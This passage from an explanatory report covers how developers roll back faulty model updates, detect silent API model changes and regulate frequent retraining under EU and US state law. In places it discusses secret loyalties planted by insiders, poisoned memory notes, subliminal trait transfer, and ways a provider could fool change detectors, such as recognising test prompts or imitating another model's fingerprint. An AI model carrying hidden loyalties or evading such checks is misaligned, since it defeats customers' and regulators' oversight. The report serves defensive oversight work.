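A rollback can be slow even when everyone agrees on it. OpenAI, for example, took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. A developer should rehearse rollbacks to measure how long they take and to confirm that the old checkpoint still works with the current software.

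### How far back to go

The right checkpoint to restore is the last one from before the cause of the problem, which may be much older than the last one that seemed normal. Suppose an engineer's change to the reward function first affects update 100, and users complain during update 120. The developer should return to update 99 and restore the old reward function, which discards 21 updates, or a little over four days of training. Going back only to update 119 would remove little of the damage.

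If the log does not reveal the cause, the developer can search the stored checkpoints. It first needs a test for the fault, which it can usually write once it knows what users are complaining about. It then tests the checkpoint in the middle of the range and repeats this on the half in which the fault must have appeared. For four weeks of updates, or 134 checkpoints, this takes at most eight rounds. The search assumes the fault stays once it appears, so a fault that comes and goes would require more tests. Meanwhile, the developer can serve users the approved reference.

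Some faults are more than four weeks old when they are found. OpenAI took months to find the reward that led its models to mention goblins habitually, which is a good reason to keep approved references for years. But restoring an old reference loses months of improvements and security fixes. If the fault is a harmless habit, it may be better to correct the reward and train the current model to drop the habit. A developer that suspects a secret loyalty should restore the old reference despite these losses, because it can't reliably test whether further training has removed the loyalty.

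### Removing what the bad checkpoint produced

After restoring the old weights, the developer should also keep interactions collected from the bad checkpoint out of the next training pass. Users gave good ratings to flattering answers, for example, so training a restored model on those ratings would teach it to flatter again. In the reward example, the developer should set aside everything collected while updates 100 to 120 were running. The interactions from update 99 are still usable once the developer rescores them with the old reward function.

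Removing only the answers that look bad from the training data may not work. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's unrelated output. This happens only when both models come from the same base model, as a faulty checkpoint and the older one that replaces it do. The developer should therefore exclude data by which checkpoint produced it, regardless of content. This is easy if every record carries that checkpoint's hash, but very difficult otherwise.

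The developer may also have used the same data to train a reward model, generate practice examples or start training a successor, as happened when GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit. Each of these needs the same check. The developer should store the excluded records where training can't access them instead of deleting them, because they are still useful as evidence and as material for new tests.

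### Rolling back memory separately

In a system with a shared memory, the model's weights and the memory have separate histories, so restoring an earlier version of one leaves the other unchanged. A restored model will still read any misleading notes the faulty model wrote into the memory, and restoring the weights will not fix a fault that came from a poisoned note.

Restoring the whole memory to an earlier date erases corrections that users have made since then and may bring back information that they asked the company to delete. An operator should remove individual entries instead where it can. To find the right entries, it needs a record of who or what wrote each one, including the checkpoint's hash if a model did.

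*Context Scaling* recommends keeping the two kinds of rollback separately auditable and having incident records attribute each harmful decision to a cause, such as a memory entry, a tool's output or a model update. An operator can investigate by running the same request on all four combinations of old or new weights and old or new memory. If the fault appears with the new memory on either set of weights, the memory is the likely cause. If it appears only when both are new, the operator may have to restore both.

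### What version pinning guarantees

Customers cannot inspect these logs. Their main protection against silent updates is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model, called a snapshot, rather than using a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases over nineteen months.

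*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently meant. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact snapshot it had evaluated, but customers still had to trust that its servers were running it. Providers can offer more, as the hosting company Replicate does by identifying each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeping older versions available, so customers can confirm that later requests go to the version they tested.

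Pinning a model's version name does not guarantee constant behaviour. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university. A dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. It gave more money to founders from elite universities both times, but the advantage in 2026 was about four-fifths as large as in 2025. The first run did not store the version name that OpenAI's system returned, so the evidence that both runs used the same snapshot is the saved program that made the requests. Facchini also could not tell whether the weights, the safety filters or the serving equipment had changed.

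*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar change in another pinned model between June and August. One part of the bias it measured halved, while a related part stayed exactly the same. How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers have no setting that fixes the software around the weights.

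Reasoning settings can also hide a change in the weights. In the medical-advice experiment from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one model could reason before answering. When it did, it answered as well as a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its own training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A customer should therefore test a model with and without reasoning, since a provider might later shorten the reasoning to save money.

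### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest way to notice a silent update is to ask the same questions regularly and compare the answers. But a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a customer must repeat the questions many times to detect a small difference. Two recent methods make this much cheaper by using the very start of an answer.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages each token's value over several requests. It then measures how far the averages have moved:

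S = (1/n) · Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and a₁(t) and a₂(t) are the average values for token t in the earlier and later samples. To judge whether S is unusually large, the program pools the two samples, splits them at random many times, and calculates how often a random split gives a larger S.

In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an established method that compares longer answers. The researchers then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in models with openly available weights. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. They found none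 in OpenAI's services, but the study ended before most of the year Facchini studied, and its threshold was too high to catch small shifts.

Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the model's answers. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

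The method sends each of five such prompts three times. If an unchanged model chooses evenly between two tokens, its three answers to one prompt will agree by chance 25% of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of the 53 services they monitored. One of these, a switch to an entirely different model, also appears in the public change log of the hosting company Together AI. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of a larger set of 131 services.

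The main weakness of both methods is that they detect a change without showing whether it came from new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and return stored answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. It also considers services that send only some requests to a substitute model, which a few test prompts could easily miss. In 2025 Anthropic had infrastructure faults that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

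Tests that identify a model from its prose can falsely indicate that a provider has replaced the model, because the provider's system prompt also changes how the model writes. *AgentProv* (2026) instead examines which tools an agent chooses to call. It detected every substitution in 630 pairs of model checkpoints, but it is less clear how well it would detect a small update to the same model.

If a model changes every five hours, a customer learns very little from an alarm at every change. Change detection would be more useful to the developer's own security team or an outside auditor, who could compare the alarms with the release log. A lasting change with no matching entry would suggest that someone had altered the weights or the prompt without approval. This check does not rely on the servers to report their own hashes, so it could expose an insider who had learned to fake them, but not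 one who hid a change in an approved update.

### Gates that customers control

Customers still have to decide whether a changed model is good enough for their product. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a procedure for doing this. A production contract lists the customer's requirements, with a measurable threshold for each. A risk-based test suite groups the tests by the harm a failure would cause. If any group falls short of its threshold, a compatibility gate blocks the new version pending review.

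In the paper's example, a company that uses a model to write software requires the model's database code to pass more than 95% of its tests, its structured data to follow the specified format every time, and its code to contain no security violations. If a version fails, the company can adjust its instructions to the model, switch to a fallback or change its own workflow, then test again.

The evidence that this works is thin. The researchers tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, with three to five runs of each, and checked many of the answers by hand. The failures they found were mainly in structured data, but database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They thought this might indicate a silent change, though random variation could also explain it. They did not run an automatic gate in a working product, so the full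 procedure is still a proposal.

Three to five runs are also far too few to enforce the paper's thresholds. A model that succeeds only 80% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time, a customer needs 59 successes in a row. No number of tests can prove that the format will always be right, so the customer's software should check the format of each answer before using it.

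A gate can hold back an update only if the old version is still available. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later, and providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. After a silent update there may be no old version to keep, in which case the gate can only alert the customer, who then needs another model to switch to. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers, so that one compromised company does not affect all of the systems. A business could keep a tested fallback from another developer for the same reason.

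Facchini recommends that every answer include a record of the version that produced it. Sharif's individual proposal for an internet standard would add a digital signature and information about the model's origin to each answer. A customer could then see when the version changed and run the gate again. The customer would still have to trust the provider's signature unless something outside the provider's control, such as secure hardware, confirmed which weights had produced the answer.

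## Which updates the law treats as a new model

Customers can test a new version only if they know it exists. Lawmakers can require developers to announce changes and to reassess a model when it changes, but they first have to decide which changes count. If every update counted, a developer that updates its model every five hours would have to file 34 reports a week. Limiting the duty to big updates might mean that it never applies, because no single update is big.

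Suppose a large developer retrains a coding model every five hours, or 432 times in 90 days. Each update lowers the model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.02 percentage points. After 90 days, the rate has fallen from 99% to 90.4%, so the model complies with almost ten times as many harmful requests as it did at the start.

### Who has to follow the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice drafted by independent experts, sets out one way to fulfil these duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

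The code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

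None of the 432 updates would create a new model under EU law. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run, whether before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle. The provider therefore remains responsible for every version.

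The rule is different for a company that retrains someone else's model. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. Such a change could make the result a new model. Few modifications are that large. The blog adds that some institutions have quickly and materially changed what an open model can do by fine-tuning it on fairly small datasets, so computing power is a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

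### When the EU code requires a new assessment

Signatories test their models at two levels. The lighter evaluations, which may be automatic, take place throughout a model's life at "trigger points" that signatories choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. A trigger point can depend on elapsed time, computing power, the stage of development or other factors. In the coding example, a weekly evaluation would find the refusal rate about 0.7 points lower after one week and 1.3 points lower after two. If the developer instead tested the model each time its total training compute doubled, it might run no evaluations in the 90 days.

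In a full assessment, the developer identifies the severe risks that the model poses, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must do this before putting the model on the market, and must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.6 requires a new assessment and an updated report when the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It gives five examples:

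- One of the conditions under which the developer had said its case would fail has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further post-training.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
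- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the assessment and the report before releasing that change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed since the last one, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

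Under these rules, small updates count together, although no provision states this outright. A developer has to ask whether its published reasons for accepting the risks still hold, and those reasons concern the model it last reported on, not the previous checkpoint. The exemptions from the six-month report work the same way. To qualify as "similarly safe or safer", a model must score no higher than a reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and have no known change that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code. A developer therefore cannot lower the standard gradually by comparing each update only with the one before it.

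Suppose the developer of the coding model stated that its case would fail if refusals fell by two points. The model reaches that limit at update 100, after about three weeks. The European Commission's chapter suggests at least 20 business days to evaluate most systemic risks. With an update every five hours, the model would go through 134 more updates in that time. The developer would have to stop updating, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, until it had finished the evaluation.

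The developer might object that it never meant to weaken refusals, so the decline was not a "deliberate change" and it could keep updating the model while it investigated. The better reading is that retraining and releasing a model are deliberate acts even when their effects are not, but the text does not rule out the objection. The developer could also try to assess the expected changes in advance, but the code has no equivalent of the exception in Article 43(4) of the AI Act for planned changes to high-risk systems that keep learning.

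The code covers a limited set of risks, and the four it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A drop in how often a model refuses requests would matter if the requests concerned hacking. But a coding model that gradually came to recommend one company's products might never trigger a new assessment.

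### The same trigger in three American states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same words, as does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). That version is from shortly before the governor signed the bill, on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

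| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who decides what "substantially modified" means | Developer | Developer, but a state office can make rules | Developer, with a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

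The laws apply to developers that have trained, or intend to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heavier duties and the penalties in the table apply to "large" developers, whose combined annual revenue with their affiliates exceeds $500 million. Companies that only build products on other developers' models have no duties under New York's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A bank whose hosted chatbot changes overnight therefore has to rely on the chatbot's developer.

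The best-documented five-hour cycle may fall outside all three laws. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. Composer 2 has 32 billion active weights, so it would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, many times what developers usually report for a model of that size. It would need about 52 trillion to reach the EU's threshold, which is much closer to current practice.

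All three laws add up the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A model that started at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and gained 10²² with each update would cross the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months. The laws have no such rule for adding up changes in behaviour. They require a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a report.

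The coding model's developer could write either of two definitions:

- **An update counts if it adds a quarter to the model's training compute.** None of the 432 updates comes close, so the developer publishes nothing.
- **A version counts if its refusal rate is two points below that of the last version reported.** The developer owes a report at update 100 and another about every three weeks after that.

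Both definitions seem to satisfy the wording, but only the second would reveal the decline. A large developer has to follow the definition it publishes, because breaking its own framework is a violation. The laws do not specify how many violations an unreported decline would involve. If the developer adopted the second definition and then published nothing, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California. It might instead count each unreported version from update 100 to update 432 as a violation, which would raise the maximum to $333 million.

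California and New York give state officials different powers to close this gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that earlier drafts let California's attorney general write rules about who and what the law covers. The final version only has a state department advise the legislature on changes. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The department could probably require developers to measure changes against the last version they reported on.

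Even a report published on time would not delay the update, because the developer can publish it at the moment of release and no official has to read it first. The EU code is stricter because it requires the developer to complete the assessment before a material change reaches users, although the AI Office does not have to approve the result.

### Wilf-Townsend's argument about continual learning

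Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that these difficulties will grow if models learn while people use them. He grants that any prediction is speculative, because no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that learns this way.

Some laws treat a model as a finished product. Legislators use training compute as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, but this works less well if the model gains abilities after training. Audits done before release go out of date for the same reason. For example, months of legitimate work at a pharmaceutical company could teach a model to help make a biological weapon. If each user's copy learns separately, regulators could have as many models to regulate as there are users.

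Continual learning would also spread control over models to people who know little about them. Today the laboratories both understand frontier models and determine what they can do, which makes them the obvious companies to regulate. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally over months of use. The agent's use causes the harm, but the developer is in a much better position to foresee and prevent it.

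Some scholars would regulate the company's policies and practices instead of the model. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning strains this approach too. Rules about how a company develops a model have less effect if important changes happen after the model has left the company's control.

The wording of the state laws supports his concern. A developer must report when it deploys a modified version, and to "deploy" means to make a model available to someone else. A model that changes while in use may never be deployed again, so a developer could argue that the duty never arises. This is less of a problem under the EU code because its signatories must keep assessing a model throughout its life, and a material change in the model's tendencies counts even without a release.

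His argument is much weaker for batch updates like Cursor's, where the company keeps the expertise and the control, so a regulator still knows whom to hold responsible. The same would be true of a model that learns continually on the company's own servers, as long as the company sets the learning rule and can stop the learning. The argument is strongest for copies that learn on users' own machines, where the developer may be unable to see or reverse the changes.

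### The case for company-level duties and monitoring

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) agree in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that tests before release become less informative as models improve by other means after training. They would keep the rules for models and add duties for the company's reporting channels, safety committees and lines of accountability. These duties apply between releases as well as at them, and can make one organisation consider related changes together. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would have to follow such rules.

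Company-level duties suit the coding example because they don't depend on deciding when an updated model counts as new. A rule that nobody may release their own change applies equally to the first update and the 432nd. An inspector can check compliance by sampling the release log, without measuring how far the model has drifted.

Goemans and colleagues also list the weaknesses of this approach. Companies may satisfy the rules on paper and change little in practice. Licensing could protect established developers from competitors, and duties on one company do little about open models that anyone can modify. The first weakness matters most for insider threats, since a company could name an approver who never refuses anything.

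Continuous monitoring would address the drift itself. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers re-evaluate deployed models when new ways of improving them appear. They also consider monitoring a possible remedy for unsafe drift under continual learning, depending on how developers implement it. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor it fairly easily by rerunning a fixed set of tests at any time, without reading users' conversations. If each user has a separate copy, monitoring may mean inspecting what the copy has learned from that person, which Wilf-Townsend warns could seriously intrude on privacy. He also raises the possibility of regulating how developers let their models change, which would be closer to a standing approval than to surveillance.

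With weekly tests, as many as 34 updates could reach the public before anyone noticed a decline. No regime described here requires every update to pass a comparison with an approved reference before release.

### Whether any of these laws separates duties inside a developer

None of these laws requires that one person change a model and another approve the change. They rely on published procedures, reports and, in Illinois, audits.

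The EU code comes closest. Commitment 8 has signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risk | Executives who run research or product development |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who "must not also be responsible" for research or product development |
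| Assurance that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The third row does separate roles, but it applies to executives and to the company's risk procedures as a whole. The monitoring executive does not have to approve individual updates and has no guaranteed power to stop one. The same engineer, several levels down, could still write a reward function and release the resulting checkpoint. A signatory can also choose a different arrangement, and a small company needs only one person in its management to support and monitor the process.

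The European Commission's chapter defines insider threats broadly, to include senior management and AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Its specific measures are narrower and include background checks, training staff to recognise insider threats, isolating models from other systems, and checking training data for signs of tampering. A company could do all of this and still let one person edit a reward function, since that edit leaves the training data untouched.

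The American laws require large developers to describe their internal governance and how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by people inside or outside the company. A developer could comply by describing two-party control or a weaker control, and would then have to follow what it described. It could later change its framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the requirement covers "unauthorized" modification, it also offers little protection against an executive who has the authority to order the change.

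New York's original RAISE Act required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, but the amended version replaced this requirement with the published framework, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The duty to report incidents would not cover many cases of tampering. Under all three laws, an unauthorised change to a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a secret loyalty before it had hurt anyone might not have to tell the state.

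Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents could still report problems through an anonymous channel, which California and Illinois require large developers to provide. Officers and directors normally see these disclosures every quarter, but the company does not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director accused in it. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed a suspicious reward might not count as a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect him.

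Illinois's audit is the most likely of these measures to expose a missing separation of duties. Under the engrossed bill, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer gets access to the unredacted documents and writes a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to implement them and given those people enough power. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who found that the same engineer wrote and released updates could say so publicly, but could call it a violation only if the developer's own framework prohibited it.
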